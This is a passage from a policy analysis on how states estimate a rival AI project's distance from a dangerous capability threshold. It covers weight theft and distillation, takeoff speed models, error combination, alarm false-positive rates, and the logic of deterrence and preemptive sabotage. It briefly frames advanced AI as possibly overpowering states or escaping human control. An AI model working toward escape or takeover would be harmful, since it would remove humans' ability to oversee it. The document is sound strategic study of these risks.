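| Steals the model, then advances at half the leader's pace | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Distills for six months at 1.5 times the leader's pace, then loses access and falls to half | 12 | 9 | 12 |

The day after the theft, the follower's data centers look the same from above, its researchers have published nothing new, and its released models score the same as before. An analyst relying on any of this evidence would still report a 12-month gap. The error could be even larger if the stolen model was unreleased. If it was three months ahead of the best public model, the follower would now be three months ahead of anything outsiders can test.

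Theft also makes an average estimate misleading. If an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that the follower has stolen the leader's best model, the average gap is 0.8 × 12, or 9.6 months. But the follower is either level or a year behind, and a government would want to prepare differently for each. Reporting both cases with their probabilities is more useful.

A follower also needs to succeed against only one of the leading developers. If five developers each had an independent 10% chance of having their weights stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. One developer with weak security could therefore let a follower obtain a leading model, even if the others guard theirs well.

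Distillation causes a different error, because its effects show up in released models. An analyst watching the last follower in the table for six months would see it gain three months on the leader, and might forecast a six-month gap by the end of the year. Once the follower loses access to its teacher, the gap returns to 12 months. Anthropic says outsiders have made a related mistake by treating Chinese companies' quick progress as proof that export controls don't work, when much of that progress came from American models. Anthropic supports export controls, so it has an interest in this reading, but the error is possible whichever policy one prefers.

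The importance of theft and distillation also depends on whether a government fears that the follower will catch up or that it will cross the threshold first. Distillation helps mostly with catching up, since the follower needs a teacher model that already has the ability. A follower that steals the weights starts from the leader's best model and could cross the threshold first if it had more chips or took fewer precautions than the leader.

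### Why the victim may not know

Stealing a model's weights by copying them leaves the originals in place, so the owner has to notice the copying or find traces of it later. According to the Google indictment, the engineer began copying files in May 2022, but Google did not discover this until about the end of 2023. At the 2026 pace of development, several generations of models would appear during a delay that long.

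A long silence is therefore only weakly reassuring. Say that the analyst starts from a 20% chance of theft and believes that a theft would leave a noticeable sign 30% of the time. If no sign appears, the chance of theft falls only to

(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8) = 0.15

Even a later jump in the follower's released models would be ambiguous evidence of theft. A thief could privately train other models on the stolen model's outputs, with no company monitoring the requests, and release only those models. Outsiders might attribute the improvement to good research or ordinary distillation.

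The target of ordinary distillation is better placed to see what a rival is doing, because every question passes through its servers. Anthropic says it caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training, and could follow the process from data collection to launch. This gave Anthropic information about an unreleased Chinese model that American intelligence agencies might have struggled to get. So a company that detects a copier learns something about its rival's plans, including which skills the rival is trying to improve.

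### Spying to measure and spying to copy

A state that wants to know how close a rival is to the threshold would like to see the rival's internal test scores and training records and, ideally, test its best model. Most of this would also be useful to a state trying to catch up. AI Frontiers warns of the "fine line" between monitoring a rival's progress and stealing the secrets needed to reach the threshold first.

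How clear the line is between assessing a rival's model and copying it depends on what the spy takes. An analyst can learn a good deal about a model from its benchmark scores, but almost nothing about how to build one. A loss curve reveals a little more, and a description of the training method may be as useful to an engineer as to an analyst. The weights would allow the most thorough evaluation, but whoever has them also has the model. Even testing a public model blurs the line, because an evaluator sends it large numbers of hard problems and keeps the answers, which could later serve as training data.

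A developer that finds a foreign spy in its evaluation records can't know whether the spy wanted only the scores or was looking for a way to the weights. The developer's government would probably assume the spy was after the weights. The spy's own government may not have settled on a purpose, since an agency that sets out to measure a model could decide to keep it once it has a copy.

Better security against theft therefore tends to hide progress as well. Katzke and Futerman see a dilemma here for a country racing to build superintelligence. Rivals that can spy successfully may keep pace by stealing the results, while those that can't may fear what they can't copy and attack the project.

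## Forecasting how fast progress would go near the threshold

An outsider who stole a rival's test scores, training records and even its model weights would know how advanced the project was that day. To estimate how much warning that gives, the outsider would also need to know how fast the project will progress, and its pace could change a great deal once AI takes over AI research. If each improvement makes the next one come sooner, a threshold that looks two years away could be only months away. Forecasters use the term "takeoff" for the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. Some expect it to take a few months, others many years.

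### How software could speed up its own improvement

In the simplest model, a developer automates all its AI research and then gets no more computing power. Eth and Davidson (2025) examine this case in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, published by the research organization Forethought. The developer's AI researchers would still improve its algorithms. Better algorithms would let the same chips run more or better AI researchers, who would find further improvements. But ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

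Which effect wins depends on a number called r. If each doubling of the total research effort so far yields r doublings of algorithmic efficiency, progress speeds up when r is above 1 and fades when it is below 1. In the simplest version, where the research done each month grows in step with efficiency,

length of each doubling = length of the previous one × 2^(1/r − 1)

At r = 0.7, each doubling takes about 35% longer than the last. At r = 1.4, each takes about 18% less time. If the first doubling takes six months, the next two go like this:

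| | r = 0.7 | r = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 6.0 months | 6.0 months |
| Second doubling | 8.1 months | 4.9 months |
| Third doubling | 10.9 months | 4.0 months |
| Total for an eightfold gain | 25 months | 15 months |

An outsider would have trouble telling these two projects apart for most of the first year. After ten doublings, a gain of about a thousandfold, the difference is enormous. The project with r = 1.4 gets there in about two and a half years and the other takes almost 27. (At r = 1.4 the formula gives infinite efficiency within three years, which only means that some limit missing from the model would stop the process first.)

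The forecast also depends on how fast progress is at the start. Eth and Davidson argue that soon after full automation, a developer could run AI researchers that outnumber leading human researchers by orders of magnitude. If the first doubling took one month instead of six, ten doublings would take about five months at r = 1.4, with the ninth taking about six days, and about four and a half years at r = 0.7.

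### Whether r is above 1

Davidson describes a common way to estimate r:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, assume that research inputs have been tripling each year. If efficiency also triples, r is exactly 1. The other estimates they list for frontier development range from 2.5-fold a year for pretraining alone to tenfold for all stages of training. Since r is the ratio of efficiency growth to input growth, both measured in logarithms, these estimates put it anywhere from 0.8 to 2.1.

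Eth and Davidson judged in 2025 that software was probably improving faster than research effort was growing. They concluded that automated research could produce dramatically more capable AI within months on fixed hardware. Ho and Whitfill (2025) are less sure in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Their estimates of the ratio between these two growth rates for image recognition, reinforcement learning and language models fall on both sides of 1, and they consider the underlying data very imperfect.

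Past efficiency gains also overstate r if they depended on ever-larger training runs, which a project with a fixed supply of chips could not do. Davidson thinks the correction is small, but gives a made-up example in which holding compute fixed cuts a year's efficiency gain from 3.3-fold to 2.5-fold. If research inputs tripled that year, r would fall from 1.1 to 0.8, so even a small correction could turn an accelerating takeoff into one that slows down.

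All of this assumes that AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues also ask how strong the feedback is now, while people still do much of it. By their figures, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on Epoch AI's index. If r is 1, research effort has to rise by about 15% per point, roughly doubling over those 4.5 points, to keep progress from slowing. If effort rose faster than that, progress would keep accelerating without more staff or chips.

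They estimate that the actual figure is at most about 9% per point, by spreading the fourfold productivity gain from Anthropic's staff survey over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. This is an upper bound because they think the fourfold figure is probably too high, and because labor is only one input to research.

However, 9% is an average over more than a year, and the return seems to be rising. AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, notes that the speed-up reported in Anthropic's staff surveys rose from 1.25-fold to fourfold in seven months. At 15 to 29 index points a year, that would be a return of 7% to 14% per point, and the top of that range is nearly enough. The comparison is rough because the earlier survey covered only heavy users of Claude Code.

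In a July 2026 note for METR, Whitfill and Cunningham, two of the paper's authors, listed several bottlenecks that could make an acceleration fizzle out, but they did not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. They could not rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities".

### How long a takeoff might last

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) simulates a leading developer's progress through three stages. In the first, AI learns to do all the company's coding. In the second, it matches the best human researcher's "taste", meaning skill at choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. In the third, it improves itself until it reaches superintelligence or progress stalls for lack of compute.

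The model focuses on taste because faster coding helps less and less once experiments have to wait for chips. With the median settings and improvements in taste alone, each doubling of the speed-up from AI takes 20% longer than the last, which corresponds to an r of about 0.8 in the simple formula. In 38% of the simulations, though, each doubling takes less time than the last.

A real project would also keep adding chips. Allowing for that, the model gave a 26% chance of going from automated coding to superintelligence in under a year, and a 43% chance in under three. One of the forecasters raised these to 30% and 60%, mostly because AI might also speed up chip design, chip production and the wider economy. That still leaves a 40% chance that it takes more than three years.

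A 2026 update predicted a somewhat slower takeoff because it included the time it takes to train each new AI model. Another of the group's forecasters gave a 25% chance that steps missing from the forecasting model would make even the fastest takeoffs last at least six months.

Forecasters also disagree about when takeoff will begin. In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, moved the median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In a later calculation, he assumed that AI was doubling coders' speed, that the gain above normal speed doubled every five months, and that a 20-fold speed-up would amount to full automation. The gain would have to grow from 1 to 19 times normal speed, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. These later forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

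In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Kwa's model puts near-complete automation years later. The model has 8 parameters, against 33 in the AI Futures Model, and assumes that compute and algorithms will keep improving at their February 2026 rates. Even with this later date, research output rises 300- to 3,000-fold by 2035 in most of the model's simulations.

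Forecasters were more cautious before this year's acceleration. In a 2025 METR study that Cunningham and colleagues cite, experts gave a median 20% chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, and skilled generalist forecasters gave 8%. By October 2026, METR estimated that the pace of research at Anthropic had already doubled.

### Reasons to expect slower change

AI researchers need chips for experiments as well as chips to run on. Epoch AI has estimated that only a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final training runs, with the rest going to experiments and other runs that did not directly produce a released model. If a developer had 100 times as much research labor and the same number of chips, Cotra's formula from the section on thresholds, in which labor and experiments matter equally, would give ten times the progress. But that formula lets labor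 make up for scarce chips fairly easily. If labor is a poor substitute, a better formula might be

research output = 2 / (1/labor + 1/compute)

where labor, compute and output all start at 1. The same hundredfold increase in labor would then not quite double output, and no amount of extra labor could do more than double it.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how well labor can replace compute by fitting two versions of an economic model to data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now call those findings inconclusive. They suggest giving research teams random amounts of labor and compute, which would be expensive. It would be cheaper to ask managers how much more they could achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both.

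Even without a shortage of compute, faster research labor speeds up only part of AI progress. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* assumes that this part is about two-fifths. Tripling the speed of research labor then raises the overall pace to 0.6 + 0.4 × 3, or 1.8 times its old level. If a shortage of compute halves that gain, the overall pace is 1.4 times its old level.

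Training time is another limit. If a new model takes three months to train, a developer can go through only four generations a year, however quickly its AI researchers have ideas. Eth and Davidson think more efficient algorithms offer a way around both limits, because experiments would need less compute and training runs would be shorter. The number of chips wouldn't stay fixed either, since better models bring in money to buy more. Cunningham and colleagues expect this economic feedback to work more slowly, and local opposition to data centers can slow it further. Such opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026.

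Some parts of the research may also be hard to automate. Suppose the cost of training a model is split equally between two processes, and AI can improve only one. Making that one ten times cheaper lowers the total from 100 units to 55, and making it free lowers it only to 50. Progress would look very fast for a while and then stall, which Cunningham and colleagues call a "growth spurt". They expect AI to help most where software can easily check the result, such as making existing code run faster, and less with designing new networks.

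They also think AI might get much better at coding, mathematics and improving algorithms before it gets much better at messier work. But AI Futures Project reports preliminary results from a company called P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste, at least on tasks with checkable answers. Research taste had been expected to be part of the messier work.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr, a strategist at the research organization RAND, makes a broader argument against a sudden takeoff. He expects superintelligence to emerge from "a thousand incremental steps", at different times in different fields and probably over a longer period than some advocates suggest. Mazarr considers biology and strategic decision-making too complex for more intelligence to bring proportional gains. Where AI does help, governments and companies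 may need years to validate its discoveries and manufacture the products, so no country would gain absolute dominance in a single moment.

This argument is mostly about how quickly AI turns into power, so it could be right even if r is above 1. A laboratory might go through a takeoff in months while its government needed years to turn the results into missile defenses, though cyberweapons could come much sooner. Mazarr also concedes that leaders who expect a sudden takeoff could act on that belief even if it is wrong.

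### What the recent acceleration says about the next one

AI progress has already sped up, so forecasters can test their theories against what happened. In April 2026, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted the performance of later models. Three of the four showed strong evidence of acceleration: Epoch AI's own index, METR's time horizons and a set of mathematics tests. The best overall fit was a pair of straight lines, one for models trained to reason at length and one for the rest. The reasoning models made a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

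Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not say exactly how fast progress had become. The fourth measure, based on a machine-learning test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. If AI assistance were speeding up all AI research, one might expect some acceleration there too, although the data start only about a year before the first reasoning models.

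The dispute is mainly about why Anthropic has accelerated since October 2025. METR attributes the acceleration mostly to AI assistance, while nostalgebraist attributes it to a single speed-up from reinforcement learning, like OpenAI's in 2024. Both may have contributed.

In December 2025, Kokotajlo also leaned towards reinforcement learning as the explanation for the faster trend, and expected the effect to wear off. If reinforcement learning uses 1% of a model's training compute, a developer can increase it tenfold and raise the total by only 9%. If it uses half, the same tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. Kokotajlo therefore thought a slowdown in the next year or two was more likely than not. No slowdown had appeared in METR's time horizons by November 2026, when they were doubling every 3.6 months, compared with about four months when Kokotajlo wrote.

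The explanations lead to different forecasts for 2027. If Anthropic had a one-time speed-up and its gains from reinforcement learning are running out, its pace should fall back towards the old 15 index points a year. If the company can keep scaling this stage, the pace should stay near 29. If AI is increasingly doing the research, each new model should help more than the last and the pace should keep rising:

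| Anthropic's pace in 2027 | Points gained in three months | Points gained in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Back to 15 points a year | 4 | 15 |
| Steady at 29 | 7 | 29 |
| Doubles again, to 58 | 15 | 58 |

By spring, the first two cases would differ by about 3.5 points, only half the gap between Anthropic's best public and best internal models in December. Outsiders who see only public models would probably need until well into the second half of the year to tell the two cases apart, though a second doubling would show up sooner.

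Even that would not prove that r is above 1, because the pace rises at any value of r when AI takes over more of the labor. To tell whether it keeps rising afterwards without more staff or chips, outsiders would need to know how much a developer spends on running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no data on this for any company. OpenAI has said that the share of its research compute devoted to running coding models internally grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026, but outsiders can't use that figure in the formula without knowing the starting share.

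### How much time a state would have

A state needs time to notice a rival's takeoff, decide what to do and act. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney argues that a takeoff lasting months to years would probably give China time to notice and respond to an American one. A faster takeoff might catch China unprepared, while a very slow one might never give the United States a decisive advantage. Delaney considers a large, sudden jump unlikely because progress has been fairly steady so far. That track record is less reassuring now, because pretraining loss at OpenAI began falling several times faster in 2026.

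Outsiders may not be able to tell within months how close a rival is to a capability jump. The public took about nine months to learn of OpenAI's faster pretraining, and METR's estimate still had a wide margin of error after eleven weeks inside Anthropic. Decisions can be much quicker when the evidence is clear. In October 1962, President Kennedy announced a blockade of Cuba eight days after the first American photographs of Soviet missile sites there. A rising benchmark score would be much more ambiguous than those photographs.

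Suppose a state needs three months to detect a takeoff, one to decide what to do and two to carry out sabotage, for a total of six months. It would finish with two and a half years to spare in a three-year takeoff, and six months to spare in a one-year takeoff. In the simple model with a first doubling of one month, a project with r = 0.7 would be about 14 times as efficient by the time the state finished. With r = 1.4, the sabotage would come too late, because efficiency in the model becomes infinite after about five and a half months.

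The state might see signs of a takeoff before AI can do all of the research, since AI assistance should speed up research before then. Kokotajlo describes a theory in which time horizons start growing noticeably faster a year or two before they shoot up towards infinity. Their growth has sped up since 2024. In December 2025, Kokotajlo thought this was plausibly the early sign but more likely a temporary effect of reinforcement learning. A state that treated it as a warning could therefore be preparing for a takeoff still many years away.

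The length of the warning also affects which responses are available. Delaney expects China to begin with cyberattacks and small-scale sabotage, which would show how seriously it took the threat and leave time to negotiate before the conflict escalated. With only a few weeks' warning, China would have to skip those steps or let the project finish.

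## Combining the estimates: a worked example

A state has to put all the earlier estimates together to know whether it has weeks or years to respond. This example uses an invented rival and illustrative numbers to show how errors combine. It is not a forecast for any real company or country.

### The inputs

An analyst's best guess is that crossing the threshold takes 100 times the effective compute behind the rival's best public model, so the distance is two factors of ten. Effective compute grows 12-fold a year, slightly more than one factor of ten. AI Futures Project assumes that scores on Epoch AI's index rise linearly with the number of factors of ten, currently by about 15 points a year. On that assumption, the rival is about 28 points short of the threshold, roughly the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5.5.

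The analyst is 90% confident that each input is right to within the factor shown:

| Input | Error either way | In factors of ten |
|---|---|---|
| The rival's compute | Factor of 2 | 0.30 |
| Its algorithmic efficiency | Factor of 3 | 0.48 |
| Location of the threshold | Factor of 30 | 1.48 |

The last column is the base-10 logarithm of the factor.

A factor of 3 for efficiency may be too optimistic. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* lists estimates of software progress with error bars running from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, and its author's best guess is tenfold. At that rate, an analyst whose picture of the rival's methods was six months old would be wrong by a factor of 3. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts the gain at 16-fold to 60-fold a year for reaching abilities that other models already have. At those rates,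 the same error would build up in three to five months.

The threshold is much harder to place. When OpenAI published its loss curve, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, said that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss, according to Don't Worry About the Vase. Kwa's forecasting model for METR shows how wide the error could be. Under its assumptions, an AI that can automate half of AI research tasks would need between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute to automate 73% of them, and between about 1,000 and 240 million times as much to automate 99%. A factor of 30 either way is modest by comparison, and is about the size of the year-and-a-half revision that AI Futures Project made to its forecast for automated coding after only three months.

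### Combining the errors

If all three guesses were wrong by the full amount in the same direction, the distance would be off by a factor of 2 × 3 × 30, or 180. That is unlikely if the errors are independent, since some will usually offset others. The standard method is to square the errors, add the squares and take the square root. *Combined Standard Uncertainty*, guidance from the US government's measurement institute, NIST, calls this "root-sum-of-squares" and applies it to standard deviations. The method works equally well for 90% margins if each error follows a bell curve.

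Because the inputs multiply and the errors are large, the analyst has to take logarithms first. The shortcut for products in NIST's *Combining uncertainty components* uses percentage errors and is an approximation that suits small ones. On the log scale,

combined error = √(0.30² + 0.48² + 1.48²) ≈ 1.6 factors of ten

The threshold is therefore between 0.4 and 3.6 factors of ten away, with 90% confidence, and the central estimate is 2. Growth of 12-fold a year is 1.08 factors of ten a year, so the central estimate in time is 2 / 1.08, or about 1.9 years, with a range from less than five months to 3.3 years.

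The analyst's agency now has money to improve one part of the estimate. The table shows what it would gain by removing an error completely:

| What the analyst learns exactly | Remaining error, in factors of ten | Range in years | Range narrows by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.58 | 0.4 to 3.3 | |
| The rival's compute | 1.55 | 0.4 to 3.3 | 2% |
| Its algorithmic efficiency | 1.51 | 0.5 to 3.3 | 5% |
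| Both | 1.48 | 0.5 to 3.2 | 7% |
| Location of the threshold | 0.56 | 1.3 to 2.4 | 64% |

Knowing exactly what chips the rival has would shorten the range of almost three years by less than three weeks. The largest error dominates because the errors are squared before they are added, and here uncertainty about the threshold accounts for 87% of the total. The result depends on the inputs. If the analyst could be wrong about compute by a factor of 10, learning the true figure would narrow the range by 16%, which might be worth paying for. Locating the threshold would still narrow it much more, but satellite images can't show where it is.

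### The growth rate

So far the example has treated 12-fold annual growth as certain. Kwa's model uses nearly the same rate, 13-fold, with compute growing 2.6-fold a year and efficiency fivefold. Others would choose a much higher rate. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Combined with a tenfold annual gain from software, growth would be 50-fold a year, and the rival would cross the threshold in 1.2 years instead of 1.9. If the software gain varies across its 80% interval, from 2-fold to 50-fold a year, the central estimate ranges from ten months to two years.

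This probably exaggerates the effect, because the growth rate and the distance are linked. If software has been improving faster than the analyst thought, past gains in ability took more effective compute than estimated, and the remaining gains probably will too. Working in index points avoids some of the problem. A rival that is 28 points short and gains 15 points a year needs about 1.9 years, however much effective compute those points take. But nobody knows what index score corresponds to the threshold either.

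### A hidden model, a theft and a faster pace

The estimate starts from the rival's best public model. If the rival has an unreleased model that is three months ahead, it has already covered 0.27 of the 2 factors of ten, and every estimated date is three months earlier.

If the rival has instead stolen a model with ten times the effective compute of its own, the distance immediately falls from 2 to 1. The error stays the same, so the range now includes the possibility that the rival is already past the threshold.

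The third change triples the rival's speed, using the top of METR's range for research at Anthropic. Effective compute would then grow 1,728-fold a year (12 × 12 × 12). The rival would cover the same distance, measured in factors of ten, in a third of the time.

Each row below makes one change to the original estimate:

| Case | Central estimate | 90% range | Chance that the rival is within six months of the threshold or past it |
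|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 1.9 years | 0.4 to 3.3 years | 6% |
| Hidden model, three months ahead | 1.6 years | 0.1 to 3.1 years | 11% |
| Stolen model, ten times the effective compute | 0.9 years | Already past it to 2.4 years | 32% |
| Speed tripled | 0.6 years | 0.1 to 1.1 years | 35% |

Tripling the speed narrows the range from almost three years to about one. The analyst knows no more than before, even though the estimate looks better informed, and has less time to use that knowledge.

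If the analyst put the chance of this theft at only 20%, the average distance would fall only slightly, from 2 years to 1.8, but the chance that the rival is within six months would nearly double, from 6% to 11%.

The changes can also interact. At triple speed, a model three months ahead would be 6.4 times ahead in effective compute instead of 1.9 times, and the central estimate would fall to about four and a half months. The effects of a stolen model and a hidden one don't combine in the same way, because a rival that has the better model no longer depends on its own.

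### Testing an alarm

The state might set up an alarm that sounds when certain signs appear together, such as a burst of chip purchases and a sudden drop in the computing power the rival sells to customers. Say there is a 5% chance that the rival is within six months of the threshold, close to the 6% in the original estimate. The alarm catches 80% of real cases and sounds in 10% of the others. In 1,000 such situations:

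| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival is within six months | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Rival is further away | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Of the 135 alarms, 95 are false, or about 70%. An alarm is therefore right about 30% of the time, a figure that is easy to confuse with the 80% of real cases it catches. Most of the errors come from the 950 situations in which the rival isn't close, because there are so many of them.

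The alarm is still informative. When it sounds, the chance that the rival is close rises from 5% to 30%, and when it doesn't, the chance falls to about 1%.

If everything else stays the same, the share of alarms that are false depends on the chance that the rival was close to begin with. It is 93% when that chance is 1%, half when it is 11% (the figure for a hidden model), and about a fifth when it is 35% (the figure after a tripling of speed). How much trust an alarm deserves therefore depends heavily on an estimate that is itself highly uncertain.

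Security agencies have long had this problem with lie detectors. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) describes a hypothetical test of 10,000 government employees, 10 of whom are spies. If the examiners set the test to catch 80% of spies, 1,606 people fail it, and only 8 of them are spies. If they use a stricter standard for failing someone, 41 people fail, but 8 of the 10 spies pass. The council assumed a more accurate polygraph than the research supports.

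Checking more often makes false alarms more likely. If the state ran its test every month on a rival far from the threshold, and the results were independent, it would have a 72% chance of at least one false alarm within a year.

Requiring a second alarm helps if the two rely on different evidence. If the second were independent of the first and just as accurate, only 23% of the cases that set off both would be false alarms, but requiring both would miss 36% of real cases instead of 20%. The council saw good theoretical reasons for combining tests on employees but found no serious studies of it. Two alarms about an AI project could easily share a source, such as the same report of a chip shipment, in which case the second would add little.

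### When the assumptions fail

The combined error of 1.6 depends on the errors being independent. For two linked errors a and b, NIST adds a further term, which comes to

combined error² = a² + b² + 2ρab

Here ρ runs from −1, when the errors always offset each other, to 1, when they always reinforce each other. If an analyst estimates efficiency by dividing a model's effective compute by a guess at its compute, an error in the guess produces an opposite error in the efficiency estimate, and the two largely cancel. But a rival that is good at secrecy may hide both its chips and its methods, leading the analyst to underestimate both. If all three errors reinforced each other fully, the range would run from "already past it" to 3.9 years.

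Errors in distance and speed can also be linked. The researcher Tom Davidson explains in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that METR's report on Anthropic persuaded him both that AI was already much better at research than he had realized and that it was improving faster. If similar evidence halved the distance in the example and doubled the speed, the central estimate would fall by three quarters, from 1.9 years to less than six months.

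Deliberate deception is harder to put into the formula. Ordinary errors are as likely to make the rival look too close as too far away, but a rival that fears sabotage will try to look further away, and one that wants to intimidate others may try to look closer. It will also learn which signs the state is watching. If the rival could cut the alarm's catch rate from 80% to 20%, 90% of alarms would be false, and the absence of an alarm would lower the chance that the rival is close only from 5% to 4.5%. The National Research Council had a similar worry about the polygraph, because the most serious spies have the strongest reasons and the most resources to train to beat it.

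The 80% catch rate and the 10% false alarm rate are invented, and a real state would have trouble replacing them with measurements. It could learn something about false alarms by checking how often the alarm would have sounded in past years, when presumably no rival was close. It could not check the catch rate this way, because no one has a list of past crossings. Even if there had been five crossings and the alarm had caught four, the true catch rate could plausibly be anything from about 30% to 99%. The polygraph has been in use for decades, yet *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (Fienberg, 2002), a statement to reporters by the chair of the council's committee, reports that the committee found no studies of tests on alleged spies or terrorists.

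Forecasts of the threshold have the same weakness. Kwa would like to test his model on data from before 2026 but thinks he probably can't, because AI automated so little research before 2025. Even Anthropic's crossing of its own research threshold, the nearest thing to a recorded case, has no agreed date. In the first week of November 2026, the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra read METR's report as showing that it already had.

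## Whether uncertainty makes deterrence more or less stable

The analyst in the worked example could only place the rival between five months and 3.3 years from the threshold. A government with an estimate that wide might hold back because it lacks grounds for an attack, or attack early because the rival might be only months away. Writers on AI deterrence have made both arguments, partly because they have different kinds of uncertainty in mind.

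### Three unknowns and seven conditions

A state may be unsure how capable a rival's AI must be to overpower it or escape human control, and how capable that AI is now. It may also be unsure how much progress it could make itself before the rival responded with sabotage, as in the MAIM proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues.

Nobody, including the developers, can yet say where danger begins. A developer knows much more than outsiders about its own progress, and can share that knowledge or hide it. A government decides at what point it would respond, and can announce that point, keep it vague or put off deciding.

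Deterrence can work despite one of these unknowns. MIRI cites Taiwan, where the United States has a policy of "strategic ambiguity". China can't be sure that American forces would fight, but both sides would recognize an invasion, and satellites would probably show the fleet gathering. A state trying to deter an AI project may face all three unknowns at once.

MIRI lists seven conditions for successful deterrence. It doesn't sort them by type of uncertainty, but most of them depend on at least one of the three unknowns:

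| Condition | Unknown that undermines it |
|---|---|
| The rival can't take the unwanted action without crossing the red line | Where danger begins |
| The deterring state can monitor the red line | Where the rival stands |
| It can communicate the red line clearly | Where danger begins; the point of response |
| Its ability to carry out the threat is credible | None directly |
| Its will to carry out the threat is credible | The point of response |
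| The threatened harm outweighs what the rival could gain | Where danger begins |
| The rival responds to costs and benefits | None directly |

The sixth condition depends on where danger begins, because a developer that may be one step from world dominance has far more to gain from that step than one that is ten steps away. If nobody knows how close the developer is, nobody can say how severe a threat would have to be to deter it.

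MIRI also doubts the fourth condition, because even with better information, sabotage may only slow a project down. Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear program, probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects, but this slowed both projects without stopping them.

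### Fear of striking too late

Jason Ross Arnold, writing for AI Frontiers, describes a "preemptive spiral". One side expects to be attacked if it appears close to superintelligence, so it considers attacking its rival first. The rival can reason the same way, and each side knows this about the other. The fear can build even if both are years from superintelligence.

Mazarr and two colleagues at RAND warn of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other with near-paranoid intensity because neither can tell when the critical moment has come. Mazarr adds that the threat of nuclear retaliation made striking first pointless, while MAIM requires states to stay ready to strike first.

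Arnold's spiral would be strongest if striking first protected the attacker. A nuclear first strike might destroy the weapons the victim would use to retaliate, but bombing a data center leaves the victim's missiles and hackers in place, so the victim could wreck the attacker's data centers in return. Fear of sabotage is therefore a fairly weak reason to attack first, much weaker than fear of what the rival's AI might become.

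### The break-even rule

Suppose a strike costs the attacker K and, if the rival really is close to the threshold, averts a loss of L. If p is the chance that the rival is close, the strike looks worthwhile when

p × L > K, or p > K / L

A government that fears subjugation will set L very high. If L is 20 times K, a 5% chance that the rival is close is enough to justify an attack. In the earlier example, about 70% of alarms were false, so an alarm meant about a 30% chance that the rival was close, six times that threshold. A government that followed the rule would attack after every alarm, and most of its attacks would hit a rival that posed no immediate threat.

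The rule assumes that the strike works. If it succeeds only a quarter of the time, the attacker needs four times the probability to justify it. The rule also leaves out retaliation unless the attacker includes it in K. Both change the result a great deal:

| Assumptions, with L = 20K | Chance needed to justify a strike |
|---|---|
| The strike always works and brings no war | 5% |
| It works a quarter of the time | 20% |
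| It also brings a 10% chance of a war costing half of L | 40% |
| It brings a 50% chance of that war instead | Over 100%, so never |

The size of L is also in dispute. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that even very advanced AI would not let a state reliably disarm a nuclear-armed rival. If Fearon is right and the true L is only four times K, the threshold for a strike that always works rises from a 5% chance to 25%. But governments act on the L they believe in, a point Karl Mueller of RAND makes in the same collection when he separates what AI can do from what leaders think it can do.

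Finally, the rule leaves out the option to wait. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the rival is close, and L is 20K. Striking now brings a certain loss of K and a 10% chance of averting a loss of 20K, for an average gain of K. If the state could wait for conclusive evidence, it would strike only if the rival was close, and its average gain would be 0.1 × (20K − K), or 1.9K. Waiting is better unless a rival that is close has more than a 47% chance of crossing the threshold before the evidence arrives.

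A vague estimate of a rival's progress encourages an early strike mainly when a state expects to lose its chance to strike before better evidence arrives. That could happen in a fast takeoff, and Arnold worries that a breakthrough could come before anyone has reliably identified it.

### When arming is hidden

The break-even rule takes the rival's behavior as given, but a rival that expects an attack may change its plans. In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) analyzed a game in which one state decides whether to make a military investment that would shift the balance of power, and a second decides whether to launch a preventive war. When the investment is perfectly visible, the threat of war deters the first state from making it, and the two remain at peace. When the investment can stay hidden, the first state may be tempted to arm in secret and reveal its new strength only once it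 is too late to prevent. The second state knows this, so it may attack without conclusive evidence that the first is arming.

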